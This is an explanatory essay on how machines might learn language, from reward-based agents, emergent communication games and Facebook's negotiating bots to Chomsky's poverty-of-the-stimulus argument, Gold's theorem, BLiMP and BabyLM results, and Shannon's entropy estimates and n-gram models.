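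OpenAI's example agent learned a fast version of Pong in an hour and won by 17 points, while people lost by 11. Agents did worse on some browser tasks, because an agent that clicks at random will almost never fill in a form correctly, so it gets no reward to learn from. OpenAI solved some of these tasks by having the agent imitate recordings of people. OpenAI later dropped Universe in favour of a collection of old console games.

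### A school for machines

*A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence*, by Facebook researchers Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni (2015), proposed putting language into the simulation from the start. The simulation has three participants, which communicate only in text. The Learner is the program in training. The Teacher is a simple script that sets tasks in plain English and gives rewards of 1 or −1. The Environment is another script, which carries out commands written in a stricter language and reports what happened.

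The Learner begins by repeating characters, then words. Next the Teacher tells it to give the Environment the order "I move", and the Learner produces gibberish until it happens to produce the right string and earns a reward. In later lessons it earns the reward only if it moves, which it can't do when a wall is in the way. When the Teacher says "pick an object", a beginner names every object it knows until one works. A better Learner discovers that it can look first. The Teacher then shows that moving and looking until an apple appears is called "find an apple", and encourages the Learner to ask for directions.

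Mikolov and colleagues put reading late in their plan. Once the Learner could cope with ordinary text, it would look things up on the Internet, and they mentioned in passing that it could then also learn about words and phrases from large amounts of text. They shared Shapiro's view that people have put most of their knowledge into language, so a system that mastered language would have access to that knowledge. But they thought learning had to start with interaction and reward.

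Mikolov and colleagues expected people to compare their school with SHRDLU's blocks world. They answered that the school would teach the Learner how to learn, and that the Learner would pick up everything else from people afterwards. But they wrote that they had no concrete proposal for building the Learner, and they doubted that methods of the time could store skills and combine them. The ability they most wanted was learning a new task from a few examples. Five years later, GPT-3 showed a good deal of this ability after training only to predict text.

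### Words in a simulated room

In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, Hermann, Hill and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) taught an agent words by putting it in a virtual room with two objects and giving it a one-word instruction, such as the name of a shape or a colour. The agent saw the room from its own moving viewpoint. It received a reward of 1 for walking to the correct object and −1 for walking to the wrong one.

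With reward alone, the agent learned nothing even after millions of rounds. Hermann and colleagues then gave it extra things to predict, including the next image it would see after an action, and the words of the instruction from what it was looking at. With these additions it learned a vocabulary of 59 words. It also learned faster as it went on, and agents that already knew 20 shape names learned new ones faster than agents that knew two.

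After training on about 90 per cent of the possible pairs of colour and shape, the agent could also follow instructions that combined words into the remaining pairs. It applied "larger" and "smaller" to new shapes almost perfectly, but was less reliable with "lighter" and "darker" on new colours. Agents needed a course of four lessons to learn to fetch an object from a room with a particular floor colour, and those that skipped a lesson failed the next one.

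This was progress over SHRDLU because nobody had to write definitions of the words. It also exposed a weakness in learning from reward, which arrived at most once a round. Prediction gave the agent something to learn from at every step, just as a language model learns from predicting every word. DeepMind continued this work, and *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) describes agents that follow instructions in commercial video games.

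### Lewis's signalling game

Other researchers hoped agents could learn to communicate without a teacher. If two agents can earn a reward only by sharing what each knows, they may settle on their own signals, a process called emergent communication. In *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, Havrylov and Titov (2017) wrote that learning to communicate through interaction was "often considered a prerequisite for developing a general AI".

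Most of the experiments used a game that the philosopher David Lewis described in his 1969 book *Convention*. A sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal that has no preset meaning. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an action. Both win if the action suits the state.

One of Lewis's examples was the sexton who hung lanterns in a Boston church in 1775 to tell Paul Revere how the British troops were coming. In a simplified version, the troops are equally likely to come by land or by sea, the sexton hangs one lantern or two, and Revere warns people about one route. The sexton can hang one or two lanterns for each route, which gives him four possible rules. Revere can warn of land or sea for each signal, which gives him four as well, so there are 16 pairs of rules.

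| Sexton | Revere | Pairs of rules | How often they win |
|---|---|---|---|
| a different signal for each route | reads the signals as the sexton means them | 2 | always |
| a different signal for each route | reads them the wrong way round | 2 | never |
| a different signal for each route | gives the same warning whatever he sees | 4 | half the time |
| the same signal for both routes | any rule | 8 | half the time |

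Two codes work perfectly, since one lantern can mean land and two can mean sea, or the reverse. The players can also get stuck, because a useful signal doesn't help until somebody interprets it correctly. If the sexton always hangs one lantern and Revere always warns of land, neither can do better by changing his own rule while the other keeps his.

### Talking Heads and neural networks

Luc Steels, who had told Brooks that robots would need internal descriptions for higher abilities, built a physical version in the late 1990s. In his Talking Heads experiment, pairs of cameras faced a whiteboard covered with coloured shapes. The agents were programs that travelled over the Internet between cameras in different cities. One agent chose a shape, found a feature that set it apart, such as being furthest left, and produced a word for that feature, inventing one if necessary. The other guessed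 which shape it meant. If the guess was wrong, the first agent pointed its camera at the right shape, and both adjusted their links between words and features. A large population of agents came to share a vocabulary for the shapes, although Steels had designed the game's rules and the learning method by hand.

From 2016, researchers replaced most of that design with neural networks. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) used a riddle about prisoners who visit a room one at a time and can leave messages only by switching a light on or off. The prisoners go free if one correctly announces that everyone has visited. With three or four prisoners, the agents found codes that worked. They learned better when training passed the receiver's errors back through the message to adjust the sender's network directly, which works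 only while the same computer is training both agents.

In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) criticised "passive learning" from large amounts of text because it taught nothing about using words to get things done. They opened with a line from a Ted Chiang story in which a linguist explains that recordings are not enough to learn an alien language. In their game, two agents saw the same two photographs, and the sender picked one symbol to tell the receiver which was the target. The agents succeeded 99 to 100 per cent of the time, but senders of one design used only two symbols for all 463 kinds of object in the photographs, roughly one for living things and one for non-living things.

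Havrylov and Titov allowed messages of several symbols and found that backpropagating through the message worked better than reinforcement learning. Mordatch and Abbeel (2017), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, called capturing the statistical patterns of text "insufficient" for agents that deal with people. Their agents moved around a simulated world and developed a simple code with a vocabulary and word order. When the experimenters removed the symbols, the agents pointed at things or guided each other instead.

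### Codes that win without being languages

Mordatch and Abbeel described their agents' code as compositional, that is, the meaning of a message depends on the meanings of its parts. For example, English speakers who know "red" and "square" understand "red square" the first time they hear it. The signalling game does not reward this property.

Suppose there are nine objects, each with one of three colours and one of three shapes, and a message consists of two symbols from a set of three. There are then nine possible messages. The number of codes that give every object its own message is

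9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 362,880

In a compositional code, one position stands for colour and the other for shape. There are 2 ways to assign the positions, 6 ways to match symbols to colours and 6 ways to match symbols to shapes:

2 × 6 × 6 = 72

All 362,880 codes win every time, and only about one in 5,000 is compositional. Neural networks don't choose a code at random, so that is not their chance of ending up with a compositional one. But the reward doesn't favor compositional codes, and *Intrinsically Motivated Compositional Language Emergence* (2020) cites evidence that networks settle more easily on unsystematic ones.

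In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) studied two agents that had to invent a language to complete a task. One agent saw an object with a colour, a style and a shape, each with four possible values. The other had to find out two of these attributes by asking two questions, and every question and answer was a single symbol. Kottur and colleagues trained the agents on 80 per cent of the 64 objects and tested them on the rest.

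| Symbols for questions | Symbols for answers | Answerer remembers the first round | Correct on training objects | Correct on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | no | 100% | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object a private code number, so the pair usually failed on new objects, which had no number. With three question symbols and twelve answer symbols, enough for one per attribute and one per value, the questioner still encoded its whole task in the first question, and the second answer meant nothing without the first. The agents used one symbol for "colour" and another for "blue" only when Kottur and colleagues cut the vocabulary further and erased the answerer's memory between rounds. The test used only about 13 new objects, so the order of the results matters more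 than the exact percentages.

The codes were also wasteful. In human languages, common words tend to be short, as the linguist George Zipf documented. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of networks to name 1,000 items, the most common of which came up a thousand times as often as the rarest. The networks gave the most common items the longest messages, often the full 30 symbols. Long messages were easier for the receiver to tell apart, and training did not penalize length. When the researchers added a length penalty, common items began to get shorter messages.

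People speak under limits that the game leaves out. Speaking takes effort, memory is short, and every child has to learn the language from a small sample of it. Adding such limits helps compositional codes emerge. *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (2020) describes passing a code through successive generations of agents, each of which learned from the last. The codes became highly compositional because regular codes are easier to learn and so survived better.

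But even a tidy code for coloured shapes has no words for anything outside the game, and people can't understand it. Lazaridou and colleagues also trained the sender to label pictures with the names people use, to bring the agents' symbols closer to human words. Agents that must talk to people have to learn a human language from people at some point, and the web already contained an enormous amount of it.

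### Facebook's negotiating bots

Agents can also drift away from a human language they already have. In June 2017 Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook published an experiment in which two programs, each with its own private values for the items, bargained over books, hats and balls. The researchers first trained the programs to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then had them practise against each other for points. When both programs kept learning during this practice, their English broke down into strings such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". Their points depended on the deal, with no penalty for bad grammar.

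The researchers wanted programs that could negotiate with people, so they held one program fixed and let only the other learn from practice. That July, newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down an AI in alarm because it had invented a secret language. Dhruv Batra, who worked on this experiment and the one by Kottur and colleagues, replied that changing an experiment's parameters was not the same as shutting down an AI. The programs had only drifted into a degraded English that worked between them.

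### Experience after text

The case for learning from environments returned after language models succeeded. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, predicted that agents would become superhuman by "learning predominantly from experience". They thought training on human data had given AI its breadth, but that progress from it was slowing. They also thought imitation alone could not take a system beyond what people already know. A model trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago, for example, might explain the physical world by spirits. To find a better theory, it would have to make predictions and learn from the ones that failed.

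Their main example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 proofs written by people and generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that experience can add a great deal to human data. But AlphaProof began with a language model already trained on text, and a computer can check a proof in moments. Finding out whether a new drug or farming method works may take months or years, so that kind of experience accumulates about as slowly as it did for Brooks's robots.

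Sutton is more sceptical of language models than the AlphaProof example might suggest. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he showed a Singapore audience a video of an infant examining toys to illustrate gaining new knowledge from experience, which he said language models could not do.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a test released in March 2026, comes close to what the builders of Universe had in mind. It is a set of small turn-based games with no instructions or words. The player has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. Scores depend on how many actions a system needs compared with people. People could solve all the games, but in that first month the best AI systems, which had been developed from language models, scored below 1 per cent.

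A low initial score was partly by design, since the foundation builds its tests to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Early scores in this series have also been a poor guide to later ones. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores on the first version, a set of static puzzles, stayed below 20 per cent for five years, until 2024. OpenAI's o3 model then did so well on it that a harder version followed in March 2025.

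The March scores are therefore only weak evidence for Silver and Sutton's view that a system needs experience as well as human data. They do not support the claim that agents must master environments before language, because these systems could already hold a conversation when they first played the games.

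## Can a language be learned from statistics alone?

The people who built robots and simulated schools mostly doubted that a machine could get the meaning of words from text. Linguists had an older doubt, about grammar. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Noam Chomsky of MIT argued that statistics about which words follow which cannot explain the difference between a sentence and a jumble. He later argued that children could not learn grammar from what they hear unless they were born with specific knowledge of the form of human languages, a view called nativism. Chomsky was mainly concerned with people, but if children need that knowledge, a program that starts with nothing except text seems to have no chance of learning grammar.

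### Colorless green ideas

Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". He assumed that nobody had ever said or written either one, so a statistical model would treat them as equally remote from English. But English speakers accept the first as grammatical, though nonsensical, and reject the reversal. Chomsky concluded that "grammatical" cannot mean "probable", and in the late 1960s he called the probability of a sentence an "entirely useless" notion.

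In 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira calculated the two probabilities. His model predicted each word from the one before it, but it did so through 16 classes of words, which it worked out for itself from newspaper text:

p(ideas | green) = the sum, over the 16 classes, of p(class | green) × p(ideas | class)

Suppose that "green" leads to a class of mostly plural nouns 10 per cent of the time, and that this class produces "ideas" once in a thousand draws. Then the probability that "ideas" follows "green" is at least 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000, even if the two words never appeared together in the newspapers. Pereira's model assigned Chomsky's sentence a probability about 200,000 times that of its reversal.

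This proves that Chomsky was wrong to assume that a statistical model must treat all unseen sentences alike, but not that Pereira's model had learned English grammar. Chomsky had also pointed out that "if" needs a "then" and "either" needs an "or", and that a speaker can put a whole sentence between the two words, including another such pair. A model that uses only a fixed number of preceding words can't connect the "then" to its "if" when the gap is long enough. That objection was correct for Pereira's model and every other model that predicted words by counting short sequences, but it doesn't apply to statistical models that can look back further.

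### How children form questions

Linguists call Chomsky's argument about children the poverty of the stimulus. His best-known example is the way English speakers form questions. They turn "The man is tall" into "Is the man tall?" by moving the auxiliary, a helping verb such as "is" or "can", to the front. A child who hears many such pairs could settle on either of two rules:

- Move the first auxiliary in the sentence.
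- Move the auxiliary of the main clause.

Two possible rules for turning an English statement into a yes-or-no question are to move the first auxiliary to the front or to move the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules work for short sentences, but they give different results for "The man who is tall is in the room". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Is the man who is tall in the room?" Moving the first auxiliary gives "Is the man who tall is in the room?", which nobody says.

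In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama tested children aged three to five by having them ask a Jabba the Hutt doll questions like these. The younger children got 38 per cent right and the older ones 80 per cent. Many of the errors repeated the auxiliary, as in "Is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy?", but none followed the first-auxiliary rule.

Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) set out the argument in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*. What children hear is compatible with many rules, yet they reliably settle on the right one. It isn't obvious how a general-purpose learning method could do that, so, according to the argument, children must have biases specific to language.

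Julie Legate and Charles Yang estimated that fewer than 0.1 per cent of the sentences people say to children would distinguish the two rules. But children hear a lot of sentences. At five words per sentence, 10 million words make two million sentences, and 0.1 per cent of those is 2,000.

Other sentences also help indirectly. A child who has heard "The man who is tall is hungry" and "He is hungry" has some reason to treat "the man who is tall" as a single unit that moves as a whole. The last step of the argument is the weakest, because the bias children need might not be specific to language. A general preference for grouping things into nested units, which people might also use for planning or vision, would favour the right rule too.

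### Gold's theorem

In 1967 E. Mark Gold published a theorem that many linguists and psychologists took as a mathematical version of the same argument. Gold defined a language as a set of strings, such as the set of all English sentences. A text for a language is an endless sequence of its strings, in any order, that includes each one at least once. After each string, the learner guesses a grammar. The learner identifies the language in the limit if, on every possible text for that language, it eventually guesses a correct grammar and never changes its guess again. It identifies a class of languages if it can do this for every language in the class.

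Gold proved that no learner can identify every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language. To see why, suppose that some learner can identify every finite language and also the infinite language a, aa, aaa and so on.

1. Show the learner "a" again and again. This is a text for the language that contains only "a", so the learner must eventually guess that language.
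2. Now show it "aa" again and again. The whole sequence so far is the start of a text for the language containing "a" and "aa", so the learner must eventually guess that one.
3. Do the same with "aaa", then "aaaa", and so on forever.

The complete sequence contains every string of the infinite language, so it is a text for that language. But the learner changes its guess infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption that it could identify the infinite language. A learner that settled on the infinite language early would identify it correctly but fail on the finite ones, since no further example could show that its guess was too large.

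The classes of grammar that linguists were using, including the context-free grammars in which phrases nest inside phrases, all contain every finite language and many infinite ones. The theorem therefore applies to them, but it depends on several assumptions:

- The learner must succeed on every text, including one that somebody has arranged to mislead it.
- It must find an exactly correct grammar, not a close approximation.
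- Nobody tells it which strings are outside the language. Gold showed that with this information a learner could identify all of these classes.
- How often a string appears tells the learner nothing.

Gold suggested three ways children might learn a language despite his theorem. The class of possible human languages might be much smaller than linguists thought, children might be getting corrections that nobody had noticed, or there might be limits on the texts they encounter. Only the first resembles nativism, and even then the theorem doesn't require the restriction to be knowledge of grammar. The theorem also has little bearing on language models, which need to estimate probabilities well but don't need to identify a grammar.

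### When a missing sentence counts as evidence

In 1969 James Horning, a doctoral student at Stanford, changed the assumption about texts by supposing that a probabilistic grammar, which gives each of its rules a probability, produces the sentences at random. His learner first treats simpler grammars as more likely, then revises this judgment with every sentence. Horning proved that for a large class of context-free grammars, such a learner almost certainly settles on the right grammar, or an equivalent one, from correct sentences alone.

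A learner that tracks frequencies can learn a grammar from example sentences alone because the absence of a sentence counts as evidence. Suppose a grammar predicts that one sentence in a hundred will have a certain form, and the learner hears a thousand sentences without it. If the grammar were right, the chance of this would be 0.99 multiplied by itself a thousand times, or about 1 in 23,000. Horning's result shows that Gold's conclusion depends on ignoring frequencies. Horning's method was impractical, because the learner searches through a list of possible grammars and would take impossibly long to reach one as complicated as English.

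Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi went further in 2007 with a learner that only predicts. It chooses the next symbol by a weighted vote among all the computer programs that could have produced the text so far, and each extra bit in a program's length halves its weight. They used a theorem of Ray Solomonoff's to show that the learner's squared errors over an endless binary text total at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the source. If that program were 10 million bits long, the total could never exceed 3.5 million. Since the text goes on forever, the predictions must become almost perfect.

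This proves that text contains enough information for an ideal predictor to learn from, without corrections or built-in grammar. But no computer can run this predictor, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, including ones that never finish. The bound is also weak evidence that children could learn this way, since a learner could make a great many mistakes in its first five years before reaching a total of 3.5 million.

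### Testing networks with pairs of sentences

Experiments were needed to find out whether a program that people could build would learn grammar. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016), Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg tested agreement between subject and verb. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb has to match "keys", although "cabinet" is nearer. They trained LSTMs, neural networks that read a sentence one word at a time and keep a running memory, on sentences from Wikipedia. A network trained to predict whether the coming verb would be singular or plural was wrong less than 1 per cent of the time overall, but 17 per cent of the time when four misleading nouns came between the subject and the verb.

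A network trained only to predict the next word did far worse, and Linzen and colleagues concluded that prediction alone was not enough to teach this kind of grammar. Two years later Kristina Gulordava and colleagues got better results from a more carefully tuned network, also trained only to predict words. They tested it on nonsense sentences like Chomsky's, which they made by replacing the words in real sentences with random words of the same grammatical type. In Italian the network chose the right verb about 85 per cent of the time, and people did so about 88 per cent of the time.

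*BLiMP* (2019) is a wider test, with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs covering 12 areas of English grammar. The two sentences in a pair have almost the same words and meaning, but only one is grammatical, as with "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". A model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Matching the sentences this closely partly answers Chomsky's objection that probability is not grammaticality, because differences in wording and meaning have little effect on the comparison. A model that counted sequences of up to five words scored about 61 per cent, an LSTM about 70, GPT-2 about 82, and individual people about 89.

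The sentences come from templates, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises them for having little variety and often making no sense. People can also judge a single sentence without seeing its partner, but the test doesn't measure whether a model can.

### A child's share of words

GPT-2 was trained on billions of words, while a child has heard perhaps 10 to 50 million by the age of five. Since 2023, an annual contest called BabyLM has invited researchers to train the best model they can on 10 million or 100 million words. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares models from the contest and from similar studies. Some of the models' BLiMP scores are below.

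| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's design | 66% | 75% |
| MiniBERTa, trained on Wikipedia | 73% | 80% |
| ELC-BERT, from the first contest | 80% | 85% |

The best score found at 100 million words was 86 per cent, for the winner of the second contest. These results are good for so little text but still below human scores, and the comparison with people favours the models in two ways. Researchers trained most of the models on the text several times, so a model that makes ten passes through 100 million words has processed a billion. Much of the text is also unlike anything a small child hears. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39 per cent of the first contest's text was developmentally plausible, and the rest included sources such as Wikipedia.

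Broad scores also hide failures on the rules that nativists care about most. Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained networks on 9.6 million words from transcripts of conversations with children. Bazin and colleagues report that one of these networks, a transformer (the design behind GPT-2 and most later language models), preferred the main-clause rule for questions only 26 per cent of the time. An LSTM preferred it 15 per cent of the time.

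Yang and colleagues ran the most direct test, with 4,500 sentence pairs on four of the classic examples. Guessing would score 50 per cent. They trained transformers on a mixture of transcribed speech and simple written text. For the versions with 10 and 50 million words, they first removed the sentences that directly demonstrate the rules.

| Rule | Sentence to reject | 10 million words | 50 million words | 100 million words, nothing removed |
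|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forming questions | "Did the man who read the book will leave?" | 56% | 54% | 52% |
| What "himself" refers to | "The boy said the girl likes himself" | 53% | 65% | 73% |
| Where a question word can come from | "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" | 68% | 72% | 82% |
| When "want to" becomes "wanna" | "Who do you wanna laugh?" | 78% | 85% | 92% |

The models learned something about three of the four rules without direct examples, and restoring those examples had no consistent effect. This is evidence against the claim that the language children hear is too limited to teach them such rules without innate grammar. But on questions, the case Chomsky himself used, the models did barely better than guessing and did not improve with more text. Children's accuracy on "himself" rises from about 58 per cent at four to 89 per cent at six. These figures are not strictly comparable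 with the models' scores, because the children had to speak or act out sentences while the models only had to choose between two, but children seem to need much less language. Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, a commercial model with far more training, and it scored above 90 per cent on every part of the test, including questions.

They also tried giving the small models a head start, for example by training them first on nested brackets or making them attend mostly to recent words. These changes raised scores on broad tests such as BLiMP but didn't reliably help with the four rules.

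### Languages that people supposedly cannot learn

Chomsky also objected that language models learn too easily. In a 2023 essay in *The New York Times*, he and two co-authors wrote that programs like ChatGPT learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". If that were true, a model's success with English would reveal little about why human languages have the form they do.

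In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues tested the claim by rewriting BabyLM's English text according to unnatural rules and training a small GPT-2 from scratch on each version. In some versions they shuffled the words of every sentence. In others they reversed all or part of the sentence, or removed the ending from verbs such as "cleans" and put a marker for it four words later. They compared the models by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses among at each step.

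English had lower perplexity than any of the shuffled versions throughout training. Random shuffles were hardest to learn, followed by shuffles that used a fixed order for each sentence length, then shuffles within small groups of words. The reversed versions were much closer to English, and the versions with displaced verb markers were nearly as easy to learn as their control. A finer test showed that the models predicted the marker better when it came straight after the verb. Kallini and colleagues think the models favour languages in which words that help predict each other are close together, as they are in human languages.

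Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, objected that the impossible languages models struggled to learn were hard for uninteresting reasons. A random shuffle has no word order to learn, and a different fixed order for each sentence length amounts to many arbitrary languages at once. They argued that the important result for Chomsky's claim was that models learned several of the other impossible languages about as easily as English.

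*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (Ziv, Lan and Chemla, 2025) then repeated the experiment in nine languages with six kinds of change. The real language was easier for GPT-2 to learn in only 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. It was easier in eight of nine languages when the change was swapping neighbouring words, but in only two of nine when whole sentences were reversed. Ziv and colleagues split text into words differently from Kallini's group and used different training settings, and they accept that such choices could have changed the result, so neither result is a strong basis for a claim about language models in general. *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (2026) calls the later evidence mixed. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) reports that larger models can learn the altered languages if the changes follow a consistent rule, in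 which case only the random shuffles would remain unlearnable.

There is much less evidence about whether people can learn such languages. According to *Language Re-generation* (2026), the best-known study, by Neil Smith and Ianthi Tsimpli in 1993, was of a single person. In 2003 Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught volunteers real Italian rules and invented rules that depended on counting words. Brain scans showed a difference between the two, but the volunteers learned the invented rules about as quickly and accurately as the real ones. The volunteers were adults, and it would be unethical to raise a child on a scrambled language. So it isn't clear that a model that learns a counting rule has done anything people can't do.

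### Machines and children

In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, Piantadosi (2024) argued that language models are genuine theories of language and that their success undermines strong claims that language is innate, since they learned grammar without having it built in. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) replied in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* that children become fluent after hearing several orders of magnitude less language than the models are trained on, and that a theory of language learning has to explain this. Katzir also rejected Piantadosi's claim in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*. He and Danny Fox have argued that models do not separate whether a sentence is grammatically correct from how likely it is.

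Much of this dispute comes from treating two claims as one. The first is that a machine can learn a language's grammar from text. The evidence for this is now very strong, because models with no hand-written grammar produce fluent English and score above 90 per cent on tests designed around the hardest examples. The second is that children learn grammar in the same way. The success of a model trained on billions of words is weak evidence for that.

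The small models are better evidence about children, but they are still inconclusive. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the BabyLM results neither refute the poverty of the stimulus nor show that innate grammar is necessary. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who worked on the impossible languages with Kallini, accept that learners need innate biases but argue that these can be soft preferences that also help with other tasks. The tests so far are consistent with that view, but they don't rule out innate biases that are more specific to language.

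Chomsky's argument was about children. To conclude from it that a program would also need built-in grammar, one has to assume that the program would have about as much language to learn from as a child does. Programs in the 1960s had less, but GPT-3 was trained on far more.

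## Why did statistical language models seem to have stalled before 2018?

The language models of the 1990s were limited even though they were trained on more text than any child hears. *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1992) described a model trained at IBM on 583 million words, more than ten times what a child has heard by the age of five. The model predicted each word from the two before it, so it could not connect the end of a long sentence with its beginning. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, had tried the same idea by hand more than forty years earlier.

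### Shannon's imitations of English

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, modeled English as a random process in which the probability of each letter or word depends on the ones before it. He made samples to show how much of the language such a process could capture. To make the sample based on pairs of letters, he opened a book at random and wrote down a letter. Then he turned to another page, read until he found that letter, wrote down the letter after it, and repeated the step with the new letter.

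| What each choice depends on | Start of the sample |
|---|---|
| nothing (26 letters and the space are equally likely) | XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ |
| how common each letter is | OCRO HLI RGWR NMIELWIS |
| the previous letter | ON IE ANTSOUTINYS ARE T INCTORE |
| the previous two letters | IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT |
| how common each word is | REPRESENTING AND SPEEDILY IS AN GOOD |
| the previous word | THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER |

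Shannon thought that a complicated enough statistical process would represent English satisfactorily. He stopped at pairs of words because the next step would have taken an enormous amount of work.

Shannon measured how predictable a source is by its entropy, the average number of bits, or choices between two equally likely options, needed to specify the next symbol to someone who knows all the earlier ones. If the 26 letters and the space were equally likely, the entropy would be about 4.8 bits per symbol. English has much lower entropy, because E is common and H often follows T. Shannon estimated that, over stretches of up to about eight letters, the structure of the language determines half of what people write. He called this share the language's redundancy. Bar-Hillel had once hoped that redundancy would make up for a computer's lack of knowledge.

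### The guessing game

Tables of letter frequencies could not measure how longer stretches of text affect the prediction of the next letter. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon used people instead, because anyone who speaks English has absorbed its statistics without trying. A person guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, trying again after each wrong guess, and Shannon recorded how many guesses each letter took. In one passage of 102 symbols, the first guess was right 79 times, and only eight symbols took more than five guesses.

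The list of guess numbers contains the same information as the passage, so the two have the same entropy. Shannon explained this by imagining an identical twin of the guesser, who would make the same guesses in the same order. The twin could recover the text from the numbers alone by making as many guesses as each number indicated.

Suppose that 80 per cent of letters take one guess, 10 per cent take two and 10 per cent take three. If each number is independent of the others, the entropy is

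0.8 × log₂(1/0.8) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.92 bits per letter

The true figure can't be higher, since any pattern in the numbers would make them easier to predict. But it can be lower. The guesser would produce the same counts by being certain of 70 per cent of the letters and torn equally between three possibilities for the other 30 per cent:

0.3 × log₂ 3 = 0.48 bits per letter

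Shannon proved that, for a perfect guesser, the true figure can't be below this second number. When his subject knew the previous 100 letters, the upper and lower bounds were 1.3 and 0.6 bits. He estimated both from a hundred samples of one biography of Thomas Jefferson, and he acknowledged considerable sampling error.

Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, had people bet on the next symbol at odds of 27 for 1. Someone who spreads the money evenly over all 27 symbols breaks even, while someone who puts a third of it on the right symbol ends up with nine times as much. The money grows faster when the text is more predictable. This method gave an entropy of about 1.3 bits per symbol.

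### Scoring a language model

A language model doesn't need to make repeated guesses, because it gives a probability for every possible next word. Its cross-entropy is the average number of bits per word that it needs for a real text:

cross-entropy = [log₂(1/p₁) + log₂(1/p₂) + … + log₂(1/p_N)] ÷ N

perplexity = 2^(cross-entropy)

Here N is the number of words, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next. Suppose a model gives these probabilities to "the kettle is hot":

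| Word | Probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| the | 1/16 | 4 |
| kettle | 1/16,384 | 14 |
| is | 1/16 | 4 |
| hot | 1/64 | 6 |

The total is 28 bits, so the cross-entropy is 28 ÷ 4 = 7 bits per word and the perplexity is 2⁷ = 128. On average, the uncertainty is the same as in choosing each word from 128 equally likely ones. The sentence has 17 characters, counting spaces, so the cross-entropy per character is 28 ÷ 17, or about 1.65 bits.

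Over a long text, a model's cross-entropy cannot be lower than the entropy of the language. Each model's cross-entropy on English is therefore an upper bound on the entropy of English, and researchers could compare it with how well people did in Shannon's game.

### Counting sequences of words

An n-gram model predicts each word from the previous n−1 words. When n is 3 it is called a trigram model, and the simplest way to estimate its probabilities is to count:

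p(hot | kettle is) = count of "kettle is hot" ÷ count of "kettle is"

There are far more possible word sequences than any text can contain. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 400 million possible pairs, 8 trillion trigrams and 3.2 billion trillion five-word sequences. A text of a billion words can contain at most one in 8,000 of those trigrams.

Most of the missing sequences are nonsense, but many are not. *Two Decades of Statistical Language Modeling* (Rosenfeld, 2000) reported that a third of the trigrams in new newspaper articles did not appear in 38 million words of other articles from the same source. A pure counting model assigns a probability of zero to each of these trigrams and to any sentence that contains one.

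Researchers dealt with this by smoothing, which moves some probability to sequences that the model has never encountered. Brown and colleagues took a weighted average of four estimates, based on the trigram, the last two words, the single word, and an equal share for every word in the vocabulary. Suppose "drank hot cocoa" never occurs in the training text, "cocoa" follows "hot" once in a hundred times, and one word in 10,000 is "cocoa". With weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01, the probability of "cocoa" after "drank hot" is

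0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.003

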